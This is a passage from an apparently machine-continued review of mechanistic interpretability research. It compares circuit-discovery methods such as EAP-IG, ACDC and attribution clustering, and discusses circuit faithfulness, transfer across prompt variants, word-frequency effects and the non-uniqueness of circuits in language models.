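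The gap was small when the network was predicting spaces and keywords, which often follow from the nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and repeated names. In the most extreme case, simplifying one head to 16 directions left 75 percent agreement on repeated words in Java and as little as 61 percent in another language. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps copy what came next. A simplification can therefore preserve most of a network's predictions while misrepresenting a mechanism that matters for a few of them.

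Results were mixed on a third task, translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. The simplified models showed no clear gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, but a small one when the commands were longer than in training.

### Interventions can also change with the inputs

Testing a surrogate on new inputs is a stricter version of the fidelity test, but ablations have a similar weakness. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules gave the same answers on the training data. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule.

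On new strings of this kind, the models mostly fell into distinct groups that followed one rule or the other. Some models had attention heads that tracked nesting violations in familiar strings. Those models usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, so an internal pattern on familiar inputs could predict a network's behavior on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues then made every head spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, but the effects on new strings were substantial, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). For one type of violation-tracking head, removing the attention pattern made models worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. For another, removing it made them better, even though the pattern's presence had predicted use of the rule. An ablation tested only on familiar inputs would have missed most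 of these effects, and a regime's result on an intervention test with familiar inputs may not hold for other inputs.

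## Clustering language model examples by the components they use

Circuit researchers usually choose a task, collect prompts for it and look for one circuit that performs it. This assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) drop this assumption in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Their method, Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), sorts the prompts into groups and then looks for a circuit for each group. Like SpRAy, DCD clusters attributions, but it scores connections inside the model instead of pixels. Each group therefore comes with a list of model parts that researchers can disable.

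### Scoring connections and circuits

DCD treats a language model as a computation graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge runs from one node to a later node that can take its output as input. Each node adds its output to a running total that all later layers receive, so the graph has many edges, with 32,491 in GPT-2 Small and about a million in Llama-3.1-8B.

An edge's attribution estimates how much the model's answer depends on it. Researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted prompt that has a different answer, such as "27 + 13 =" for "10 + 50 =". They could patch the corrupted activation into one edge at a time, but that takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates all the effects at once:

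$$s(e;x)=(a'_e-a_e)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_e}.$$

Here $a_e$ is edge e's activation on prompt x, $a'_e$ is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and m measures how strongly the model favors the right answer.

The slope at one point can be misleading. If m = min(a, 1) and the activation a falls from 2 to 0, m falls by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the edge gets a score of zero. A refinement called EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and original inputs. The average slope in this example is 0.5, which gives the correct change of −1. The method then averages each edge's scores over all the prompts and keeps the top edges as the circuit (the top 5 percent in most of the experiments below).

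To test a circuit C, Rai and colleagues let its edges work normally and feed every other edge the activations from the corrupted prompt. They then calculate faithfulness as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where G is the whole model, ∅ is the model with every edge corrupted, and m is the raw score of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. If m is 4 for the whole model, −1 for the corrupted model and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. A circuit with m = 5 would score 1.2, and one with m = −2 would score −0.2. The score becomes unstable when the whole model barely outperforms the corrupted one, because the denominator is then close to zero.

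### One faithful circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues first deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. An example of an entity-binding prompt is a statement that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, followed by a question about what box D contains. The researchers extracted three circuits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each from 600 prompts, and tested them on 200 new prompts per task.

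| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit is nearly useless on the other's task, but the circuit from the mixed prompts works on both tasks. It is mostly a combination of the other two. Twenty-eight percent of its edges are in both separate circuits, 15 percent are only in the addition circuit, 55 percent are only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 percent are in neither.

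High faithfulness doesn't show how many mechanisms a dataset contains. Including components that a prompt doesn't need usually lowers the score on that prompt only slightly, so a circuit that contains two mechanisms can score well on both kinds of prompt. For example, a circuit containing both units of the two-unit network that computes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x) has a faithfulness of 1 on positive and negative inputs. The single unit of a network that computes 2x directly has the same scores, although only the first network uses different units for positive and negative inputs. This difference appears only after finding a circuit for each group separately and testing it on the other group.

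With EAP-IG, the result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. Plain EAP showed the effect in seven of nine combinations. On the mixture of addition and entity binding, its circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively captured only addition. Rai and colleagues therefore say that mechanisms can merge unnoticed, but not that they always do.

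The edge counts are also a reason for caution about comparing circuits by their edges. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43 percent of the addition circuit's edges. Yet it does just as well on addition, so the model didn't need the other 57 percent for that task.

### Variants of a single task

The next experiment tested whether one task can involve several mechanisms. It added two tasks to the first two: naming the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and continuing a repeated sequence of words. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, varying the number of people or objects, the phrasing, or the labels (for instance, "Person X" instead of a name). They compared variants that differed in only one of these ways.

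For each pair of variants, they tested whether each variant's circuit transferred to the other. A circuit failed if it scored below the other variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor. To set the floor, they repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how much an unchanged circuit's score varied. The median floor was 5.6 points, where 100 points is a faithfulness of 1.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
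|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs, three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 86 one-way pairs are hard to interpret. In one set of entity-binding prompts, eight objects are in eight boxes. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth object's own circuit scored 0.93. But the eighth object's circuit worked well on questions about the first. The mechanism for the eighth object may include the one for the first, or the two may be different mechanisms that share some parts.

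The eight positions also don't look like eight regimes. On the same model, the overlap between circuits declined steadily with the distance between positions, and transfer weakened too. A computation that changes gradually along the list would produce this pattern, and any boundary between positions would then be as arbitrary as the cuts in the parabola.

The seven pairs that transfer in neither direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them compare names with letter labels in the recipient task, one in each model. Another compares three-person recipient prompts with prompts that have an extra sentence, and the last three compare the eighth object with an earlier one.

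Some of these failures are much larger than others. On Qwen, the circuit for the third object scored 0.39 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth object's own circuit. The eighth object's circuit scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, compared with 0.98 for the fourth object's own circuit. This also counts as a failure because the shortfall of 5.9 points is just above the floor of 5.3.

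The floor includes noise from the choice of test prompts, but it also leaves out noise from the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits found from two halves of the same variant's prompts had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58. This is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges in either circuit. Overlap in the seven pairs ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, and two random sets of edges would have an overlap of about 0.03.

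Low overlap is not enough to establish different mechanisms. Two variants of sequence completion in Llama had an overlap of 0.40, within the range of the seven failing pairs, but still transferred both ways. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also reports distinct circuits with low overlap that are all faithful on the same task.

### From attribution scores to clusters

In those experiments, the researchers knew which variant each prompt belonged to. DCD-Cluster, their implementation of DCD, is designed to find the groups without that information.

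The method first converts each prompt's EAP-IG edge scores into a list of ones and zeros. An edge gets a 1 if it belongs to the smallest set of edges that together hold at least 99 percent of the prompt's total attribution, ignoring signs. For example, if four edges score 6, −3, 0.95 and 0.05, the total is 10. The first two hold 90 percent and the first three hold 99.5 percent, so the list is (1, 1, 1, 0).

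The lists have up to a million entries, so the method compresses each one to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the lists differ most. K-means then groups the prompts, and EAP-IG looks for a circuit in each group as it would for a whole dataset.

K-means needs a value for K. When the dataset mixed several tasks, Rai and colleagues chose K with the gap statistic:

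$$\mathrm{Gap}(K)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W_K^{(b)}-\log W_K.$$

$W_K$ is the total spread within the K clusters, and $W_K^{(b)}$ is the same quantity for the b-th of B artificial datasets, whose points are scattered evenly over the range of the real data. A large gap means the real clusters are tighter than clusters found in data without structure. The method picks the smallest K after which adding another cluster brings no clear improvement.

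When the dataset contained variants of only one task, the gap statistic typically suggested 10 clusters, although there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set the number of clusters, K, to the true number of variants, which they call an "oracle choice". The single-task results indicate what clustering can recover when the number of groups is already known.

### Clusters compared with random groups

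On datasets that mixed tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. The clusters' circuits were also task-specific. In GPT-2, for example, circuits from sequence-completion clusters had high faithfulness on sequence-completion prompts and close to zero on nearly all recipient prompts, and the reverse held for the recipient clusters. In the random-partition control, which used groups of the same sizes, the circuits worked about equally well on both tasks, as we would expect from the mixing experiment.

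This is a clear success, but the test was easy because the tasks are worded so differently. Clustering the raw inputs would probably separate them too, and as with REALM, it would be a stricter control than random groups. There were also more clusters than tasks. GPT-2's two tasks produced seven clusters. Two of these consisted of letter-label prompts, and the circuit from one of them was not especially faithful on such prompts.

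Within single tasks, Rai and colleagues focused on the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction. The clusters separated the two variants in all seven pairs. Every prompt for the recipient task fell in a cluster dominated by its own variant, as did 87 to 99 percent of prompts for entity binding. Random assignment would give 50 percent.

The circuits from these clusters gave weaker results. In four of the seven pairs, they formed two clear blocks, with some circuits working on one variant and some on the other. A fifth pair had a fainter, lopsided version of this pattern. Random groups also produced a boundary in two of the seven pairs. This comparison favors clustering, but the difference is small, and the seven pairs are not independent because three are the same comparison in different models. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the clusters'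 circuits were not consistently more structured than those from random groups.

A clean cluster can therefore form even when the transfer test shows no difference. In Llama, the circuit for each of the three kinds of sequence-completion prompt also worked on the other two kinds. But the attributions differed enough for k-means to form a cluster in which 199 of the 200 prompts were of the simplest kind.

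### What the settings contribute

DCD-Cluster needs no readable experts, but it still has a prior, because the user chooses the corrupted prompts, the attribution method, the 99 percent threshold, the 20 dimensions, the clustering algorithm, K and the size of the circuits. Some of these choices matter little. Results were similar without the conversion to ones and zeros, and a standard measure of cluster quality was stable when the number of dimensions changed.

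The attribution method matters much more. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG and relevance patching to find circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task. EAP-IG is also not always the more accurate method. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, its circuits for the recipient task leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those found by direct activation patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

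Whether two groups of prompts seem to share a mechanism can also depend on how finely researchers divide the model. Li and Subramani found that disabling a task's own EAP-IG circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. When they used single neurons instead, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy far more than disabling another task's. But the neuron circuits varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4 percent of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 89 percent for heads and blocks.

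Li and Subramani's experiment is also closer to the intervention test from the first section, because it disables the circuit, whereas Rai and colleagues disable everything outside it. To apply that test to two clusters, Li and Subramani would need to disable the edges found in only one cluster's circuit and compare how much performance drops on each cluster.

Rai and colleagues describe their clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested with circuits. This seems right, because the clusters help researchers choose which groups of prompts to compare, but the evidence comes from the transfer tests.

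### Families of prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, cluster finished circuits instead of attribution scores. Their method, ACC++, traces a separate circuit for every prompt. For each attention head that matters to the answer, it identifies the signals that make the head attend where it does. A signal is one earlier component's output along one direction. ACC++ removes the strongest signals in turn until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that produced those signals.

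Franco and colleagues traced the circuits used by prompts from the recipient task and repeatedly merged the groups of prompts whose circuits overlapped most. The resulting families differed between the two models they compared. GPT-2 had two families, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second in the opening clause. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, had more and smaller families, which followed surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

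Both GPT-2 families used the same attention head to copy the recipient's name to the output, but the head received very different signals. When the recipient came second, several earlier heads marked the name with a signal whose description, generated by a language model, was "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, the signals concerned more general features of parallel structure. Franco and colleagues consider these machine-written descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive.

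The transfer results of Rai and colleagues, however, show that one circuit can nearly serve both families of prompts. In GPT-2, the circuit for prompts with the recipient second scored 0.55 on prompts with the recipient first, almost as high as the 0.59 scored by the circuit for those prompts. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, where the recipient-first circuit scored 0.52 on recipient-second prompts and their own circuit scored 0.85. The two findings are compatible, because an edge can carry different signals on different prompts. Rai and colleagues count it as the same edge each time, whereas Franco and colleagues would record two signals.

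### Many small rules in one prompt

All of these methods put each prompt in a single group, which fails if a prompt uses several mechanisms at once. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found such a case in Llama3-8B in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They identified a circuit for the four basic arithmetic operations with an average faithfulness of 0.96, which by the usual standard made it one mechanism. But when they examined its neurons, they found a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules.

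One neuron, for instance, was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. For "226 − 68 =", many of these rules apply, and each slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. About 45 percent of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the other three.

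Disabling all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule from 95 percent by an average of 29 points. Accuracy on other prompts generally fell less. Some of this difference follows from the method, which assigned neurons to rules based on which prompts activated the neurons. Accuracy didn't collapse, partly because the remaining rules still supported the right answer.

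Each of these rules is a kind of regime because it covers a recognizable group of inputs, but the groups overlap too heavily for any division of the prompts into separate clusters to represent them. The rules also don't appear in a graph whose smallest parts are heads and whole feed-forward blocks, which may be one reason Rai and colleagues found no addition variants that failed to transfer in both directions.

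### Clustering components instead of examples

Another approach groups the model's parts and allows each prompt to use any number of groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for neurons. It describes each neuron by the input tokens that drive it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, then groups neurons with similar descriptions using spectral clustering, the technique behind SpRAy. The user chooses the number of clusters.

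Researchers can easily test a cluster of neurons by switching it off. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Disabling a cluster labeled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Disabling another cluster, which promoted the names of capital cities, made "Texas" the top answer. Most of the other clusters had little effect when disabled individually.

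Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that led the model to give dangerous advice about pills in 28 percent of its answers. Switching off a cluster labeled as a safety redirect raised the rate to 88 percent. But switching off another, labeled "medication safety deflection", lowered it to zero, the opposite of what the label suggests. Both clusters therefore affect the behavior, but their labels are a less reliable guide to what they do.

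Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, express each weight matrix in a small language model as a sum of many simple matrices, called subcomponents. Training favors decompositions in which each input needs only a few subcomponents, and it requires the model to keep working when the others are removed, even in the most damaging combinations.

Subcomponents that are often needed together can be merged into larger components. The merging rule balances the information needed to describe more components against the information needed to list which ones each input uses, so the groups depend partly on how the two are weighted. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used this step because most subcomponents were understandable without it.

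Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the decomposition with a different random seed and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart. The vectors that make up the matched subcomponents had an average similarity of about 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect match and about 0.13 for untrained decompositions. They are unsure how much this difference between runs matters. They suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions, in which case two runs could disagree without either being wrong.

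## Different circuits for common and rare words that do the same job

Circuit searches can also return different edges for the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by keeping a task fixed and changing only how common the words in the prompt were. Circuits for common and rare words had different edges but worked about equally well on each other's prompts, which the researchers call phantom specialization.

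### One copying task, five sets of words

Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target, which followed the same five words earlier. Meaning and grammar don't help, so the model has to copy.

All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, centered at about 2.4, 8, 29 and 100 occurrences per million tokens of the models' training text. Each band has 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. In a control condition, prompts instead use words from all four bands, with common words picked more often.

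Bayat Makou and colleagues used five models from Pythia, a family of open language models whose training text is public, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, drawing new words each time, for a total of 75. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9 percent of the time in every band. The smallest copied correctly only 30 percent of the time on the rarest words and 67 percent on the most common, so its results are less reliable.

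### How ACDC chooses edges

The circuits come from ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced to automate a slow manual search. ACDC starts with the whole model and works backward from the output. At each edge, it replaces the activation with one from a corrupted prompt, in this case a prompt whose last five words are random, so that there is nothing to copy. It deletes the edge permanently if

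$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

Here G is the full model, H is what remains of the circuit so far, e is the edge and τ is a threshold. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. Bayat Makou and colleagues write the rule with the total divergence instead of the increase. But their circuits end with divergences of 0.21 to 0.71, far above their thresholds, which are below 0.002, so their program presumably uses the increase.

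Each deletion changes the circuit in which ACDC tests the next edge. Consider a network with two paths, p and q, that both copy an input x, and whose output is min(p + q, 1). When x is 1, either path is enough to make the output 1. ACDC therefore deletes whichever path it tests first, because the output stays the same, and then has to keep the other. The two possible circuits both reproduce the network's output exactly, but they have no path in common.

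The data can also determine which path ACDC keeps when two paths are almost interchangeable. Suppose that ACDC always tests p first and that τ is 0.0010. On common words, removing p alone raises the error by 0.0011 and removing q alone raises it by 0.0009, while on rare words these values are swapped. ACDC then keeps only p for common words and only q for rare ones. A difference of 0.0002 thus produces what looks like complete specialization.

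Real searches show this sensitivity. Conmy and colleagues noted one case where the testing order affected their results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports an experiment on the recipient-naming task in GPT-2 that shuffled the order of the attention heads within each layer while keeping the threshold fixed. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found signs of near-ties in Pythia. They ranked all edges by EAP-IG, the attribution method from the previous section, and for each ACDC circuit set a cutoff that kept as many top-ranked edges as the circuit contained. Of the edges that ACDC selected in only one condition, 59 to 84 percent ranked below the cutoff, compared with 20 to 32 percent of those it selected in all five. Most edges that seem specific to a band are therefore marginal by another method's ranking.

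### Different edges, similar accuracy

Overlap in this table is the Jaccard overlap from the previous section. Accuracy is the share of targets that a circuit predicts correctly when all other edges carry corrupted activations.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
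| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Changing the frequency band lowers the overlap by only 0.013 to 0.032. The drop is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency influences which edges ACDC selects. But repeating the extraction within a band changes the circuit far more. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three extractions for a band. Yet a circuit from one extraction was about as accurate on another extraction's prompts as on its own prompts. Someone who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words would see an overlap of about 0.37 and could easily mistake it for evidence of two mechanisms.

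To measure transfer between bands, Bayat Makou and colleagues start with a universal core, the edges found in all five conditions. They then add edges from one condition's circuit and compare the gain in accuracy on other conditions with the gain on that condition. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose 73.3 points on other conditions and 75.6 points on the condition the edges came from, a ratio of 97 percent. The lowest ratio was 81 percent, in the 70M model.

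They describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. However, in all five models, the gains on a circuit's own condition equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges probably include everything outside the core. If so, the ratio compares whole circuits, and we can learn little from it about the rarest edges.

The averages also obscure that circuits transferred better from rare words to common ones than the reverse. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 percent on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7 percent on the rare ones. The rare bands' own circuits averaged about 83 percent on those bands, so the common-word circuits lack something that helps with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of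 the edges in the common-word circuits. That suggests one mechanism that needs more of its parts on harder inputs, rather than two mechanisms. The groups still differ functionally, so "phantom" is too strong a word for the difference.

**The shared core.** In the 1.4B model, the universal core alone recovers 14 percent of the full circuits' accuracy. A looser core keeps a circuit's edges if they appear in at least three of the five conditions. In the models above 70M, it closes at least 99 percent of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit. The looser core varies somewhat from band to band, with an average overlap of 0.656 in the 1.4B model.

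The universal core contains a recognizable copying mechanism. Some of its heads attend to the previous token, and others are induction heads, which use that information to copy. In the 1.4B model, the core includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They copied all the activations at the final position of one layer from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94 percent of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

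This result shows less than it seems to, because the swaps were made at the layer where they worked best, usually a late one. In the 410M model it was layer 23 of 24, where the model has probably already computed the answer. The result is good evidence that the last layers handle answers from all bands in the same way, but two different copying mechanisms could have produced those answers.

### Keeping an edge or keeping everything its source sends

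Whether a circuit seems faithful can depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit. Source-level evaluation, which researchers often use, keeps every edge that leaves a component if at least one of that component's edges is in the circuit.

In the two-path network, a source-level test can give a broken circuit a perfect score. Suppose the proposed circuit has two edges, one from the input to p and one from q to the output. These edges don't connect, so the circuit fails an edge-level test. But a source-level test keeps every edge leaving the input and q, because each is the source of a selected edge. This includes the edge from the input to q, which completes the q path.

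In Pythia, source-level evaluation raised the universal core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 points in the 1.4B model, from about 12 percent to about 97 percent. A researcher who used only source-level scores could conclude that the strict core explains the whole task. They could also miss differences between circuits, because circuits with the same sources but different edges would get identical scores.

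### A control with two known mechanisms

Finding no separate mechanisms means little if the tests could not have detected them, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Each transformer has four layers and four attention heads per layer. A prompt consists of a cue, six different tokens and a query that repeats one of the six. Under the first cue, the model has to output the token that followed the query's earlier occurrence. Under the second, it has to ignore the six tokens and look up the query in a fixed table that it memorized during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different right answers.

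Seven models learned both rules almost perfectly. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether each model used different parts for the two rules. They replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the last three layers with averages, and separately did the same to the feed-forward blocks. A model passed if one replacement lowered its accuracy by at least 50 points on one rule and kept it within 10 points of normal on the other, while the other replacement did the reverse.

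Six of the seven models passed. In one of them, disabling attention lowered accuracy on the copying rule from 100 percent to zero but left accuracy on the memorized rule at 100 percent. Disabling the feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy on the memorized rule to 20 percent and left accuracy on the copying rule at 99 percent. The seventh model also used attention for the memorized rule, so the researchers excluded it.

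They then applied ACDC and the same overlap and transfer tests to the six models, and all six met the success criteria set in advance.

| | Same rule, repeated extraction | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Transfer | 0.999 | −0.056 |

The first transfer figure compares a circuit's accuracy on another extraction's prompts with its accuracy on its own. The second is the ratio of gains described earlier, so a value near zero means that one rule's extra edges produced almost no gain for the other rule. Circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of about 0.141 by chance, so the overlap of 0.211 is only a little above chance.

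This is the clearest match between regimes and mechanisms of any case so far. An ablation confirmed that the two groups of prompts depend on different parts of the model, and the circuit search then recovered this division. It is also an easy case, because one rule depends mainly on attention and the other on feed-forward blocks, and the researchers kept only models with a clean separation. The control shows that the tests can detect separate mechanisms, but they could still miss two that share most of their heads.

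### A second task and smaller differences

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement. A prompt such as "The curtains near the scaffold" should be followed by "are" rather than "is", even though the nearer noun is singular. They matched word lengths in three frequency bands and extracted another 75 circuits from the same five models, including circuits for two unmatched conditions.

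Circuits from the matched bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated extractions, and the ratio of gains was between 94 and 99 percent. Only the 410M model showed a statistically significant advantage for circuits on their own band, and that advantage was just 1.9 points. The rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the one-way pattern reversed in four of the five models. This supports the explanation that circuit size caused the pattern in the copying task.

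On the copying task itself, circuits had a small advantage on their own condition, of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in all five models. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of activations from corrupted prompts, and they conclude that the replacement method had probably created it. But zeros also reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the three largest models, which left little accuracy to compare. Average activations reduced accuracy less. With them, the 1.4B model's gain on other conditions was only 66 percent of its gain on the circuit's own condition, although the difference was not statistically significant. A weak preference for the circuit's own band remains possible.

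The copying comparison would detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points about 80 percent of the time, depending on the model, so it could easily miss smaller ones. Three levels of detail also leave room for real differences:

- **Position:** ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at all positions in the prompt at once. Two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still seem to share it. A check using attributions found slightly different patterns across positions for different bands, but no one has tested transfer with separate circuits for each position.
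- **Signals:** One edge can carry different information on different prompts, as Franco and colleagues found for the recipient task.
- **Timing:** The models settle on a prediction later for rare words, at 78 to 90 percent of the way through their layers, compared with 61 to 72 percent for common words. The cause is unclear. This is a real effect of word frequency, but it could be a gradual one with no boundary between rare and common.

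### Many circuits for one behavior

If one behavior has many valid circuits, finding a different circuit for each group of inputs is unsurprising. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a tiny XOR network and also tested the effect of network size. As the two hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, possibly because the network had less spare capacity.

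It was not feasible to list every circuit in a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The problem therefore doesn't seem to be limited to networks trained on logic gates.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports the most extreme example in a language model. Its search method penalizes edges that earlier circuits have already used. On the recipient task in GPT-2, it found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both always scored the right name higher. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 percent, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 circuits found this way, only 11 of the 7,382 edges appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, when the searches differed only in their random starting points, still only 20 of 6,560 edges did.

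Part of the apparent conflict with the shared core in Pythia comes from what the circuits had to reproduce. In the GPT-2 experiment, a circuit only had to give one name a higher probability than another, whereas ACDC searches for a circuit that preserves the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The same paper tested this difference with another search method, Edge Pruning. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.064 when they only had to favor the right name and 0.340 when they had to match all the probabilities. A more demanding target leaves fewer alternatives, as robustness to parameter noise did in the networks that Braun and colleagues analyzed.

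The 20 circuits share only 11 edges, but those edges alone were enough to answer over 90 percent of the prompts correctly, and three of them were enough for 86.7 percent. The low overlap may largely reflect differences among edges that matter less.

Whether those three edges look essential as a set also depends on the choice of inputs. When the researchers banned all three, their search could no longer find an accurate circuit for the whole task. With the same ban, it could find accurate circuits when they searched separately on prompts with the recipient first and prompts with the recipient second, the two families that Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2.

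### Redundancy as part of the mechanism

One reply is that the circuits are non-unique only because the search discards part of the mechanism. The mechanism of the two-path network is "p or q", so a circuit containing only p or only q is faithful but incomplete. On this view, the single correct description includes both paths and the fact that either is enough.

This is right about the example, and it means that a search for the smallest faithful circuit will always miss one of the two paths. Disabling p alone, q alone, and then both would reveal the redundancy, because only the last step changes the output. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a similar result for the three edges in GPT-2. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, while removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. But these edges form a single chain from the input to the output,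 so removing one should already break it. Simple redundancy does not explain why removing a second does so much more damage.

These models also don't seem to contain complete spare circuits. Removing one circuit from the two-path network would leave the other path working and accuracy at 100 percent. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed a circuit from Pythia, accuracy was zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and never more than 0.44 percent. In GPT-2, removing the first of the two nearly separate circuits left accuracy at 46.2 percent, no better than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Some of this damage may come from false or missing signals reaching the rest of the model where edges were removed. But the simplest explanation is that the alternative circuits share some essential edges and differ in the parts around them.

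Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results directly support the claims that circuit extraction is unstable and that multiple valid circuits exist, but are only consistent with independent pathways inside the model. Disabling several circuits separately and together would test for such pathways.

The reply also covers only some of the non-uniqueness. One description can list several redundant paths, but some of the accounts that Méloux and colleagues found assign different logic gates to the same units. Listing more paths would not settle which gates are right.

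When comparing regimes, transfer between circuits matters more than overlap, as it did for the prompt variants that Rai and colleagues compared. But redundancy can hide a real difference. If rare words relied more on path p and common words more on path q, either path might still be enough for both groups, and every transfer test would succeed. Weakening p by the same amount for both groups could reveal the difference, provided that q was also too weak to make up for the loss.

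## Grouping inputs by which causal model explains them

A circuit shows which parts of a network a behavior depends on, but two groups of inputs could use the same parts and still produce different intermediate results. Causal abstraction tests what those results are. Researchers write down a simple algorithm for the task, propose where the network stores each of the algorithm's intermediate values, and check whether changing the activity there has the effect the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe activation patching, circuit analysis and many other interpretability methods within this framework.

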